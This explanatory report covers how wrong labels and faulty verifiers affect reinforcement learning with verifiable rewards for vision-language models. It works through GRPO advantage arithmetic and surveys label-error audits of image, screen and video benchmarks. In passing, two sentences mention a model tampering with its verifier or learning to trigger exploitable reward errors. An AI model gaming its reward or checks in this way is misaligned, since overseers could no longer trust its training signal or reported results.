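# Label noise and scarce verified data in reinforcement learning for vision-language models

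## How a label becomes a reward, and what a wrong label does

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images or video as input. It can answer a question about a photograph, read a chart, find an object or choose where to click on a screen. Developers usually train such a model on large amounts of text and images, then improve it with reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, each answer is scored, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores each answer by comparing it with a stored reference answer, called the label. The score, or reward, is usually 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.

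*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in verifiable rewards, traces the name RLVR to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's developers paired these rewards with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that most open reasoning models now use. The early successes were in mathematics and programming, and researchers have since applied the method to visual tasks. *From Exploration to Exploitation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists image classification, object grounding (finding the thing a phrase describes), segmentation, medical reasoning, video understanding and the operation of graphical interfaces.

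The reward depends on a label written by a person or another model, and that label is sometimes wrong. The program then rewards a wrong answer or withholds the reward from a right one, and the model learns from that reward. Checked labels for images and video are scarce, and researchers disagree about what to do. Some rely on the training algorithm to tolerate the errors. Others correct the reward during training, clean the data beforehand, or try to manage with few human labels or none. Much of the disagreement is about whether real annotation errors behave like the random ones in most experiments, whether a correct answer shows that the model read the image correctly, and whether unreliable rewards cause errors that matter for safety. All of these questions depend on how a single training step works, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

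### One question through the training loop

A training example might consist of a photograph of a kitchen counter, the question "How many mugs are on the counter?" and a label naming one of four options: A for three, B for four, C for two and D for five. The label should be A, because there are three mugs, though a sugar bowl beside them looks rather like a fourth.

The current model first answers the question several times over, with some randomness in its choice of words. Each complete response is a rollout, typically some reasoning followed by a final answer. Suppose there are eight. The verifier, the program that does the checking, extracts the final answer from each rollout, compares it with the label and returns a reward. GRPO then turns the eight rewards into eight advantages, which measure how each rollout did against the rest of its group:

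$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\bar r$ is the average of the eight rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the words of a rollout more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The larger the advantage in either direction, the larger the change. The algorithm usually also uses clipping to limit how far one update can move a probability, and a KL penalty to pull the model back towards a reference copy, normally the model from before reinforcement learning began.

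GRPO uses the label only to divide the model's own answers into rewarded and unrewarded ones, so a mistake in the label can affect training only through answers the model already gives. Supervised fine-tuning, the older alternative, trains the model to reproduce the label itself, including any mistakes in it.

### What counts as a match

The verifier usually requires an exact match for a word or a number, perhaps after removing spaces and converting capitals to lowercase. It compares option letters for a multiple-choice question and uses a geometric check for a location. For example, Xu and colleagues trained models to click on the right element of a screenshot, and gave the reward if the click landed inside the label's bounding box.

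When the answer is a box, the usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and labeled boxes divided by the total area they cover together. Xu and colleagues set the IoU threshold at 0.5 for object detection. The same ratio works for time intervals in video, with seconds in place of area. A trainer can skip the threshold and use the IoU as a graded reward.

These checks differ in how much label error they tolerate. An option letter is either right or wrong. A click box that is a few pixels too wide gives the same verdict as a correct one on almost every click. For intervals, a slightly larger label error can change the verdict from pass to fail. Suppose an event in a video runs from second 10 to second 20, and the model answers correctly. If the label is three seconds late, from 13 to 23, the IoU is 7/13, or 0.54, and the answer passes at a threshold of 0.5.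 If the label is four seconds late, the IoU is 6/14, or 0.43, and the same correct answer gets no reward.

### Wrong labels and faulty verifiers

A reward can also be wrong when the label is right. If the label is 0.5 and the model answers 1/2, a verifier that compares strings will reject the answer. Gupta and Joshi identify four places where errors enter the loop: the reference label, answer extraction together with the verifier's settings, the checking program, and any access that lets the model tamper with the verifier. In one audit they cite, four configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

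Better software can fix a faulty verifier but not a wrong label, because in the second case the verifier is correctly comparing the model's answer to a wrong reference answer.

Both faults produce the same two kinds of error in the reward. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier rewards, and a false negative is a right answer that it does not. The false-positive rate, $\rho^+$, is the share of wrong answers that are rewarded, and the false-negative rate, $\rho^-$, is the share of right answers that are not. "Right" here refers only to the final answer. Gupta and Joshi point out that this is a choice, since a designer who also wants sound reasoning would count a lucky guess as a false positive.

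Faulty verifiers often make one kind of error more than the other. According to the survey, rule-based mathematics checkers are right at least 99% of the time when they accept an answer, but they recognise only 86% to 93% of correct answers. A wrong label can cause both kinds of error on the same question, because every correct answer is denied its reward and any rollout that matches the wrong label is rewarded.

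### Eight rollouts and four possible labels

Suppose five of the eight rollouts about the mugs end in A, two in B and one in C. With the correct label A, the five A rollouts each get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. The rewards have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.625 \times 0.375} = 0.484$. Each A rollout therefore gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.625)/0.484 = +0.77$, and each of the others gets $(0 - 0.625)/0.484 = -1.29$. Training on these advantages makes the model more likely to count three mugs.

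If the annotator mistakes the sugar bowl for a mug, the stored label is B, and the same eight rollouts produce very different advantages.

| Stored label | Rollouts rewarded | Mean reward | Advantage if rewarded | Advantage if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 5 | 0.625 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| B (wrong) | 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| C (wrong) | 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| D (wrong) | 0 | 0 | none rewarded | 0 |

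Each of the two B rollouts gets +1.73, more than twice what a correct rollout got under the correct label. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the general rule that, with all-or-nothing rewards, the advantage of a rewarded rollout is the square root of the ratio of unrewarded to rewarded rollouts. For label B that is $\sqrt{6/2}$. GRPO therefore reinforces each rewarded rollout more strongly when the rewarded answer is rarer. This is useful on a difficult question with a correct label, because a rare success gets a lot of weight, but with a wrong label that weight goes to a rare mistake.

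The positive advantages across the group sum to 3.87 under label A and 3.46 under label B (own arithmetic), so one wrong label pushes the model towards the wrong answer almost as hard as the right label would have pushed it towards the right one. Under label B, most of the equal and opposite penalty falls on the five correct rollouts, which each get the same −0.58 as the rollout that counted two mugs.

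If the stored label is D, which is just as wrong as B, the model learns nothing from it. No rollout counted five mugs, so every reward is zero. Every reward therefore equals the mean, which makes every advantage zero.

### Active and inactive wrong labels

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, use this difference to classify wrong labels. They call a wrong label active if the model has a nonzero probability of producing that answer, and inactive if the probability is zero. In the example, B and C are active and D is inactive.

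Under a strict reading of the definition, nearly every wrong label is active, because a language model gives almost any string some tiny probability. In practice, a label's status depends on whether its answer appears among the rollouts. If the model gives a wrong answer 25% of the time, a group of eight rollouts has about a 10% chance of not including it. If the model gives it 2% of the time, that chance is about 85% (own arithmetic). A label's status can also change during training, as the model picks up mistakes or drops them.

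Yang and colleagues tested both kinds of wrong label on Qwen3-4B-Base, a text-only model with four billion parameters, using 800 mathematics problems. For inactive noise, they replaced correct labels with strings the model was unlikely to output. For active noise, they replaced correct labels during training with wrong answers the model had just generated. Before this training, the model averaged 24.8% over six mathematics benchmarks. With 10% of labels wrong, plain GRPO raised the average to 44.5% under inactive noise and 38.2% under active noise. With 50% wrong, the averages were almost equal, at 36.1% and 35.5%. With 90% wrong, they were 36.2% and 21.7%. Because the gap varies so much, the kind of noise does not predict the size of the damage very well, but only active noise left the model below its starting score. Yang and colleagues then proposed online label refinement, which replaces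 suspect labels with the model's own majority answer during training.

Inactive labels also hurt training, as the drop from 44.5% to 36.2% shows. Each one wastes the computing time spent on its eight rollouts. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes a second effect in the training of software agents, which is that inactive labels shrink the update. The algorithm averages the update over every rollout in a batch, and a rollout with zero advantage adds nothing to the sum but still counts in the divisor. If half the batch has zero advantage, the update is half the size it would be if the average left those rollouts out. Some variants of GRPO, such as DAPO, which Gupta and Joshi name, avoid this by discarding any group whose rewards are all equal, so that an inactive wrong label wastes only computing time.

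An all-zero group can come from a wrong label or from a correct label on a question the model cannot yet answer, so we can't tell from the zeros which labels are wrong.

### Self-gating

Suppose the model were better at counting mugs, and all eight rollouts ended in A. With the wrong label B, every reward would be zero and the label would have no effect on training. Xu and colleagues call this loss of effect when a model is consistently right a "self-gating effect". They suggest that it partly explains why the vision-language models in their experiments kept learning from data with many wrong labels.

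This explanation is a conjecture. Xu and colleagues describe follow-up tests that varied how the data was preprocessed. These tests show that the tolerance is not an artifact of formatting, but they do not test the mechanism. A direct test would count how often mislabelled questions produce groups with equal rewards.

The closest thing to such a count comes from speech recognition. In *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets*, Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026) trained a model to transcribe customer calls to banks, using another speech recogniser's imperfect transcripts as labels. They sampled rollouts in groups of four and rewarded each with one minus its word error rate against the label. They call the way this training handles label errors "self-limiting rather than self-correcting". If the label has a wrong word where all four rollouts have the right one, each rollout loses the same amount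 of reward, and subtracting the group mean removes the penalty. If a rollout reproduces the wrong word with probability $p$, the push towards the error grows in proportion to $p$, whereas supervised fine-tuning applies the full push every time.

Before GRPO training, a wrong word from the transcript appeared in only 10% to 30% of the rollouts. After supervised fine-tuning on the same transcripts, it appeared in more than 95%. The final fine-tuned model reproduced nearly all of the transcripts' errors. GRPO training filtered out many of them, but it was much less effective when errors were isolated. The final GRPO model reproduced 27% of the errors in passages with eleven or more, but 68% in passages with just one.

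Gating helped even though the student began with a word error rate of 66% on the banking calls, because its mistakes were mostly different from those in the transcripts. This suggests that gating should be weakest where the labeller and the model tend to make the same mistakes, as they might with a sugar bowl that looks like a mug. The analogy with images is also limited. When a transcript has errors, the reward can still rank the rollouts by the many words that are right, but a multiple-choice question has only one answer, so it contributes only error if its label is wrong and active.

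Consistent rollouts can also preserve a mistake. If all eight rollouts end in B and the label is wrongly B, every reward is 1 and every advantage is again zero, so training neither reinforces the mistake nor corrects it. Kumar and colleagues saw a similar effect when they ran GRPO after supervised fine-tuning. The rollouts had come to share the transcripts' errors, the spread of rewards within a group fell from 0.06–0.09 to about 0.01, and GRPO could repair only a little of the damage.

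### How much of the signal survives

To see what reward errors do over a whole training set, one can ask what reward an answer earns on average. A right answer earns 1 unless the verifier wrongly refuses it, so its expected reward is $1 - \rho^-$. A wrong answer earns $\rho^+$. Write $r^* = 1$ for a right answer, $r^* = 0$ for a wrong one and $\tilde r$ for the reward that the verifier actually gives. Then

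$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

The first term is the same for every answer. If the model is right with probability $p$, the average reward is $\rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,p$, and subtracting it, as GRPO does, leaves

$$(1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,(r^* - p)$$

Without errors this would have been just $r^* - p$. The factor in front is J:

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

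J is the share of the true reward signal that remains after the verifier's errors. Statisticians call it Youden's index, a measure of how well a test discriminates. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that rewards right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that rewards wrong answers more often.

The result is exact if the algorithm only subtracts the mean, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. Ordinary GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which errors change too. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) derives the full expression, in which the signal is J divided by the standard deviation of the noisy reward, instead of 1 divided by the standard deviation of the clean reward.

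The extra factor can have a large effect. With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, J is 0.7. On a question that the model gets right five times in eight, the expected gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers falls from 2.07 to 1.40, or 68% of its original size, which is close to J. On a question that the model gets right 95% of the time, the gap falls from 4.59 to 1.65, or 36% (own arithmetic). When nearly every answer is right, clean rewards hardly vary, and GRPO magnifies the few differences that remain. Random errors make the rewards vary more, which removes most of that magnification.

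### When learning slows, stalls or reverses

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether errors in the reward merely slow training down or change where it ends up. They modelled each question as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The options here are the recurring ways in which the model might answer. Let $b$ be the probability that the model answers wrongly. In the simplest case, with one good answer and one bad one, it changes over time as

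$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\bigl[b(1-b)\bigr]^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noisy reward. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J settles the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out and errors only make the process slower. At zero the model stands still on average. Below zero wrong answers multiply until they take over. Rad and colleagues sum up the positive case as "rate, not fate".

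The equation assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right, that the learning steps are small, and that the model generates fresh rollouts for every update. It also assumes that the model gives the right answer at least occasionally, since training cannot amplify an answer that never appears. The final assumption, and the one ordinary practice most often breaks, is that there is no KL penalty. With a KL penalty, the pull of the reward and the pull of the reference model balance at an intermediate point, which Rad and colleagues show depends on J. El Mansouri and colleagues separately prove that under a KL penalty the final accuracy is strictly lower with errors than without, and longer training does not recover the difference. A fixed training budget has a similar effect because errors slow learning and the run ends before it converges.

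Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python programming. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 problems with unit tests, randomly flipping the test results at chosen rates. They left out the KL penalty and repeated each setting five times. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt. After two passes through the data, it solved 20.8% with clean rewards, 18.6% at J = 0.7 and 13.4% at J = 0. At J = −0.1, its score collapsed to 0.16%. The theory predicted both this order and the change from improvement to collapse as J falls below zero.

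The prediction about where training ends up remains untested, because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy ones still behind. The results also depend on more than J. At J = 0.3, a run whose errors were all false negatives reached 16.0%, while one whose errors were all false positives reached 14.6%. The collapse at J = −0.1 may be partly due to the training software, which gave zero reward to responses that ran past the length limit. Rad and colleagues suspect that these responses became more common as the model got worse.

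Other experiments show that the model also matters. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which Lv and colleagues flipped all the rewards for a question together. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark with 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.85% with none flipped. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, even though J is 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only slower learning.

The theory also fits wrong labels poorly because each rollout in the programming experiment had its own independent chance of an error, whereas a wrong label affects every rollout on its question in the same way. With label B, all five A rollouts are false negatives, so $\rho^-$ is 1, and two of the three wrong rollouts are false positives, so $\rho^+$ is 2/3. J on that question is therefore −2/3. With label D, it is 0. J is thus negative on questions with an active wrong label and zero on questions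 with an inactive one (own arithmetic). A positive J for the whole training set helps with such questions only if what the model learns from correctly labelled images carries over to them.

### More options, more tolerance

With that reservation, we can calculate how many wrong labels a multiple-choice training set can hold before the signal is gone. This calculation was done for this report and does not come from the cited papers. Suppose each question has $K$ options and a share $n$ of the labels, the noise rate, is wrong. Assume that a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the $K - 1$ wrong options.

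A right answer misses its reward whenever the label is wrong, so $\rho^- = n$. A wrong answer earns a reward only if the label is wrong and also names that particular option, so $\rho^+ = n/(K-1)$. Therefore

$$J = 1 - n - \frac{n}{K-1} = 1 - \frac{nK}{K-1}$$

$J$ reaches zero when $n = (K-1)/K$. At that noise rate, each of the $K$ options, including the correct one, is stored as the label with probability $1/K$, so the label carries no information about the answer.

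| Options | J at 20% noise | J at 50% noise | J at 80% noise | Noise rate where J = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (yes/no) | 0.60 | 0 | −0.60 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.33 | −0.07 | 75% |
| 37 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.18 | about 97% |

The last row corresponds to a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds that Xu and colleagues used. Their plain GRPO runs fit it loosely, with accuracy still rising at 80% wrong labels and falling at 100%. For answers with many possible values, such as a number or a place to click, J is close to $1 - n$ because a random wrong label almost never matches the model's own mistake. Yes/no questions are more vulnerable because, when the label is wrong, it is the only other answer, so every wrong rollout is rewarded.

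The tolerance depends entirely on the assumption that wrong labels are spread evenly. If annotators and the model instead make the same mistake, so that each wrong label matches the answer the model gives when it is wrong, then $\rho^+$ is also $n$ and $J$ is $1 - 2n$, which reaches zero at 50% noise regardless of the number of options. Exploitable errors, which the model can learn to trigger, are a separate danger that this calculation does not cover.

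A second weakness is that the calculation assumes label errors are drawn afresh each time a question is used, whereas a stored label is fixed. If training passes over the same images ten times, the mug question returns ten times with label B, and GRPO reinforces B each time it appears among the rollouts. The model can eventually memorise B as the answer for this photograph, even though J for the whole training set is well above zero. This is more likely with a small training set, because the same number of steps means more passes over it.

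Yang and colleagues found that, with half the labels wrong, the model's accuracy against the true answers rose together on correctly and wrongly labelled problems early in training. Later, accuracy on the wrongly labelled problems fell behind while accuracy on the others kept improving. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but so would a simpler cause. The model is never rewarded for answering a wrongly labelled problem correctly, so it improves on those problems only through what it learns elsewhere. Rad and colleagues' experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it drew a new random error for every rollout, leaving the model no fixed mistake to memorise.

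## How many multimodal labels are wrong, and why checked ones are scarce

When researchers re-check image and video labels, they find faults in about 2% to more than a third of them. The range is wide partly because some teams annotate more carefully than others, and partly because auditors counted different things as faults. A loose bounding box, a question with two good answers and a label for an object that isn't in the picture affect a reward very differently, so the share of labels found faulty is not the same as a noise rate. Most audits also cover test sets, which are smaller than training sets and are used to compare models, whereas rewards usually come from training sets.

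### Objects misnamed and objects missed

The simplest image label records whether something is in the picture. POPE, a common test of whether models report objects that are not there, asks six questions, such as "Is there a chair in the image?", about each of 500 photographs from the MSCOCO dataset. Three of the six are labeled yes and three no. These labels come from MSCOCO's annotators, who searched every image for 80 kinds of object. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck all 500 photographs and agree on yes, no or ambiguous for each question.

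They found that 9.3% of the yes labels were wrong and another 13.8% ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the no labels. Annotators usually gave a wrong yes because they mistook one object for a similar one, such as a scooter for a motorcycle, parsley for broccoli, or a kite over someone's shoulder for an umbrella. They usually gave a wrong no because they overlooked something, such as a person behind glass. Many of the ambiguous cases depend on definitions, so looking more closely at the image won't resolve them. For example, MSCOCO's annotators were inconsistent about whether a teddy bear is a bear. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) describes an earlier correction of POPE, which also dropped questions that people could not answer, such as whether a table with a bag on it and no food is a dining table.

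POPE's "no" labels were less reliable on harder questions. When POPE picked the absent objects at random, 0.3% of these labels were wrong and 1.3% were ambiguous. When it picked objects that often appear alongside the ones in the photograph, 2.2% were wrong and 7.3% were ambiguous. Such objects are more likely to be in the picture but unannotated.

If a trainer used these labels as rewards and left out the ambiguous ones, the label would wrongly be "yes" for 9.0% of absent objects and "no" for 2.2% of present ones (own arithmetic). The errors would therefore mostly reward the model for reporting objects that are not there.

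Models also make some of the same mistakes as the annotators. On the random version of POPE, InternVL2.5-26B gave 60 false yes answers according to the original labels and 111 according to the corrected ones. It must therefore have agreed with at least 51 of the roughly 139 wrong yes labels (own arithmetic), and reinforcement learning on those labels would reward its wrong answers. Ovis2-8B agreed with at least 23. The correction also moved InternVL2.5-26B from first to tenth among 17 models ranked by their average over POPE's three versions.

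### Phrases and boxes

RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg are datasets for models that locate objects. Each example pairs a phrase that picks out one object in a photograph with a box around that object, and either can be wrong. Chen, Wei and colleagues checked the validation and test sets of all three by hand for *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models* (2024). They found errors in 3,054 of RefCOCO's 21,586 annotations (14%), 5,201 of RefCOCO+'s 21,373 (24%) and 675 of RefCOCOg's 14,498 (5%). The errors included typos, phrases that did not match the object, and inaccurate boxes.

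The wording of the phrases may explain part of the difference. RefCOCO+ excludes location words, so its annotators had to rely on appearance instead of writing phrases like "far left person". RefCOCOg's phrases are longer, averaging 8.4 words against 3.6 for the other two datasets, which leaves less room for confusion.

Removing the faulty annotations raised models' accuracy by only 1.57 to 3.08 points. The published counts imply that CogVLM-Grounding matched about 80% of the faulty annotations in RefCOCO and RefCOCO+, and 56% of those in RefCOCOg (own arithmetic). Some of these faults, such as a typo in the phrase, leave the box correct and so would not affect a reward. In other cases the model may have learned the annotators' mistake. The totals don't show how many faults are of each kind, but they do show that a 24% error rate need not mean that 24% of rewards are wrong.

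An auditor's standard matters just as much for screenshots. ScreenSpot tests whether a model clicks the right element of a screen when given an instruction. In *OS-ATLAS*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) found errors in about 11.32% of the test's examples and released a corrected version, ScreenSpot-V2. According to the *AndesVL Technical Report* (2025), the corrections covered spelling, ambiguous instructions, overly similar questions and misplaced boxes.

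A year later, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a blind check in *VenusBench-GD* on 500 examples from each of six such benchmarks, including their own. They judged 10.8% of the examples from the corrected ScreenSpot faulty. Most of the faults they counted were loose boxes, so the corrections had not necessarily failed. They called a box inaccurate if the misaligned part exceeded roughly 40% of the element's true area.

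| Benchmark | Inaccurate box | Several possible targets | Other faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGUI | 11.6% | 6.4% | 6.6% | 24.6% |
| OSWorld-G | 9.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 14.2% |
| ScreenSpot-V2 | 9.2% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 10.8% |
| UI-Vision | 6.0% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 10.4% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 2.2% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 4.6% |
| VenusBench-GD | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 2.6% |

The auditors' own benchmark has the lowest rate. The check was blind, but the auditors also defined what counted as a fault and had built their benchmark with those faults in mind. ScreenSpot-Pro, a test on professional software, has the next lowest rate. At least two annotators reviewed every example in it, according to *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025). Careful review seems to work, though it still leaves an error in about one example in twenty.

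A loosely drawn bounding box causes scoring errors only for clicks near its edges. If the box is too large, clicks that just miss the button earn a reward, and if it is too small, some clicks that hit the button don't.

### Several right answers

A label can be correct and still leave out other correct answers. On a shopping site, a product's picture and name usually open the same page, but the annotator draws a box around only one of them. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by carrying out each click in a live web application and comparing the result with that of clicking the labelled element. The applications were Gitea, which hosts code, and Oscar, an online shop.

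For three models with seven or eight billion parameters, about one in five clicks that the box rule rejected on Gitea, and about one in three on Oscar, had done what the instruction asked. ScreenSpot-V2 consists of still images, so people had to judge the rejected clicks by eye. They accepted 6.4% overall, with 14.4% on web pages and about 1% on phones and desktop software.

Correcting labels would not remove these false negatives, because the labels are right. But the false negatives did little harm in training. Yuan and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model with GRPO, rewarding the equivalent clicks too, and found no stable gain across three random seeds and four test sets. Perhaps this is because a model that learns to prefer one of two equally good links performs no worse. Multiple-choice questions with two defensible options may do more harm, since the rejected answer and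 the rewarded one can depend on different interpretations of the picture.

### Intervals in video

Labeling video also requires deciding when an event starts and ends. *TimeLens* (2025) audits three widely used datasets in which a model reads a short description of an event, called a query, and gives the event's start and end times. Charades-STA has clips of daily life that last about 30 seconds, while the videos in ActivityNet Captions and QVHighlights average two minutes or more.

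The researchers required each query to be clear, describe something that happens in the video, differ from the other queries on the same video, and not reveal where in the video the event occurs, as "ending credits" does. They required the interval to contain everything in the video that fits the query and nothing that doesn't.

Annotators found these conditions too abstract to apply, so the researchers turned them into a list of concrete errors, such as an event that happens several times or never. In the resulting procedure, called "diagnose-then-refine", an annotator watches the whole video on mute and checks its queries for each error, without seeing the original start and end times. If a query fails, the same annotator revises it or chooses a new event, then marks the start and end. The researchers gave both jobs to one person so that annotators who had just spotted an error would be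 less likely to introduce a similar one. A different annotator then checks every example, and any batch with too many errors is redone.

In Charades-STA, 20.6% of the examples broke the rule against near-identical queries and 34.9% had inaccurate annotations. Only the inaccurate annotations distort a reward, since two near-identical queries with correct times just make the same event count twice. The effect of a wrong time depends on the size of the error, because *TimeLens* and many other training recipes for this task use the IoU itself as the reward. A correct answer loses only part of its reward if the label is slightly shifted.

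The corrections reversed some of the rankings. On the original Charades-STA, two open models trained with reinforcement learning, VideoChat-R1-7B and Time-R1-7B, had developer-reported mean IoUs of 60.8 and 58.1, while Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro had 34.6. On the corrected version, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 52.8 and the open models fell to 33.7 and 36.6. On ActivityNet Captions, Time-R1-7B went from three points ahead of Gemini-2.5-Flash to 19 points behind.

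One explanation is that the open models had learned the original annotators' habits, including their errors. But *TimeLens* also reports that annotators revised or replaced 2,467 of the 3,363 queries in the new Charades set, and 6,463 of 9,404 across all three sets. A model tuned to the old style of query would do worse on the new one even if every original timestamp had been right.

A smaller correction had a milder effect. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Tempo-R0*, fixed inaccurate boundaries in the QVHighlights test set by hand. The share of answers with an IoU of at least 0.5 rose from 78.5% to 84.7% for their own model and from 74.8% to 79.7% for Chrono, a competing model, so their model stayed ahead. The comparison covers only two models on one dataset, but it suggests that boundary errors alone may lower scores without reversing rankings.

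### Retraining on new labels

*TimeLens* applied the same checks to a sample of existing training data and found an even higher error rate than in the test sets. Many queries were very vague or described events plainly absent from the video, so the team discarded the annotations and started again from the videos. Gemini-2.5-Pro picked out events spread across each video, wrote a query for each event, gave the event's start and end times, and then checked its own work. The resulting dataset, TimeLens-100K, has about 100,000 annotations on 20,000 videos.

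They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, on either the original data or TimeLens-100K, and tested both versions on the corrected benchmarks.

| Corrected benchmark | Mean IoU, original training data | Mean IoU, TimeLens-100K |
|---|---|---|
| Charades | 35.6 | 48.3 |
| ActivityNet | 31.3 | 43.1 |
| QVHighlights | 44.6 | 56.7 |

A gain of about 12 points on every benchmark is large, but it does not measure how much label errors lower scores. The new data has new queries about new events as well as new times, and a stronger model wrote all of it. The new training queries also follow much the same rules as the corrected test queries, which makes training and test more alike. Isolating the effect of label errors would require keeping the original queries and correcting only the times.

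Some of the gain carries over to VUE-TR, a benchmark with human annotations from a different team. The final TimeLens-7B model scored 45.1 there, compared with 36.0 for the model it started from and 41.6 for Gemini-2.5-Pro. It also benefited from a better way of encoding time and from choices about which examples to train on, so its lead over the starting model is not due to the labels alone.

Gemini-2.5-Pro is also far from a perfect annotator. Its answers reach an IoU of 0.5 for only 61.1% of queries on the corrected Charades benchmark and 75.9% on the corrected QVHighlights. Its labels in TimeLens-100K are probably better than that, because it could choose events that were easy to time. But this leaves the training set with fewer of the events that are difficult for a model.

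Other teams have people check some of their data. *When Rewards Disagree* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes PARSE-60K, a set of 60,000 video annotations in which Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-VL took turns writing annotations and judging them. Three annotators reviewed half of the set, which matters because a judging model can't be relied on to catch mistakes it would have made itself. If any example scored below 6, Li and colleagues regenerated its whole batch of 1,000. This happened to 28.3% of the batches, a figure that counts every batch with at least one low score and so isn't the error rate for individual annotations.

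### Why checked labels are scarce

A mathematics problem from a textbook or competition usually comes with an answer that the author worked out and many students may have checked since. A program can compare that answer with a model's almost instantly. For a photograph, someone has to write both the question and the answer, and make sure the picture allows only one answer, which is where many of the faults above come from.

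Some visual tasks are much easier to label correctly than others. A geometry exercise has a printed answer like any other mathematics problem, but someone still has to check that the diagram matches the text. A medical image may need a specialist to read it, and sometimes the image alone does not settle the diagnosis. A web page, in contrast, already contains labels, because its code records the position and name of every button. Wu and colleagues collected 37 million elements from web pages and still had 7.7 million after simple rules removed badly rendered or lopsided pages. Desktop and phone software had no comparable source of labels, so the team explored it automatically on simulated devices and real computers.

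Even the web labels are limited to instructions such as "click the Open button". They don't support instructions such as "delete the last file", which require someone to work out what the user wants. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write this second kind of instruction from screenshots taken before and after an action.

Checking video takes the most time. The *TimeLens* annotation manual instructs annotators to watch the entire video before and after answering. The videos average about 100 seconds, weighted by the number of annotations, so two viewings take over three minutes per annotation. That adds up to about 520 hours for the 9,404 annotations in the test set, which is a tenth of the size of TimeLens-100K. Handling all of a video's queries in one sitting would roughly halve the total (own arithmetic). Neither estimate includes pausing to find the exact start and end, rewriting the query,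 or the check by a second annotator.

Much of what people annotate also never reaches the finished dataset. For the basic tasks in their benchmark, Zhou and colleagues started with about 28,000 annotated elements on 2,000 screenshots and kept 3,459, or 12%. They used existing models to remove examples that were ambiguous or too easy. Reinforcement learning is just as selective, because a question that the model always gets right produces equal rewards, which teach it nothing. In one experiment, *TimeLens* selected about 12,000 suitably difficult examples from its 100,000 annotations. Performance peaked early, and training of the final Qwen2.5-VL models stopped after only about 2,500 examples.

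Selecting for difficulty can raise the share of wrong labels. The *TimeLens* recipe measures difficulty as one minus the IoU between the model's answer and the label, so a correct answer to a question with a wrong label looks like a failure on a hard question. A difficulty filter is likely to pick out more of these errors when the original data contains more of them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines the same effect in image classification, where researchers have built difficult test sets by collecting images that models get wrong. It estimates that about 36% of the images in one such set, ImageNet-Hard, have a wrong label. The estimate combines an existing relabelling of ImageNet with the judgements of a single annotator, who could not decide on many of the images. Adjusting for that annotator's measured mistakes raises the estimate to 44%.

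Trainers therefore most need checked labels for the questions that a model gets wrong, but those are also the questions a second model is least able to check. People have to check them instead, and the cost of their time is one reason some researchers try to train with few human labels, or to replace those labels with the model's own majority answers.

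## The view that training can absorb wrong labels

Much of that checking would be unnecessary if training could tolerate wrong labels. GRPO has some tolerance, because an inactive wrong label provides no training signal and an active one only reinforces answers the model already gives. If most labels are right and the mistakes are scattered, training should still favor the right answers. Some researchers also think a better training rule can help a model tolerate a larger share of wrong labels.

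The main evidence for this view in vision-language models is an experiment that Xu and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. They replaced a known share of the labels in two datasets with wrong ones, trained a model on the altered data, and tested the model against the original labels.

### Wrong boxes and wrong breeds

Most of the runs used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model with three billion parameters. For the first task, Xu and colleagues took 500 examples from ScreenSpot for training and another 500 for testing, each set split equally among phones, web pages and desktop software. They made each wrong label by drawing a box the same size as the true one at a random place in the screenshot where the two did not overlap.

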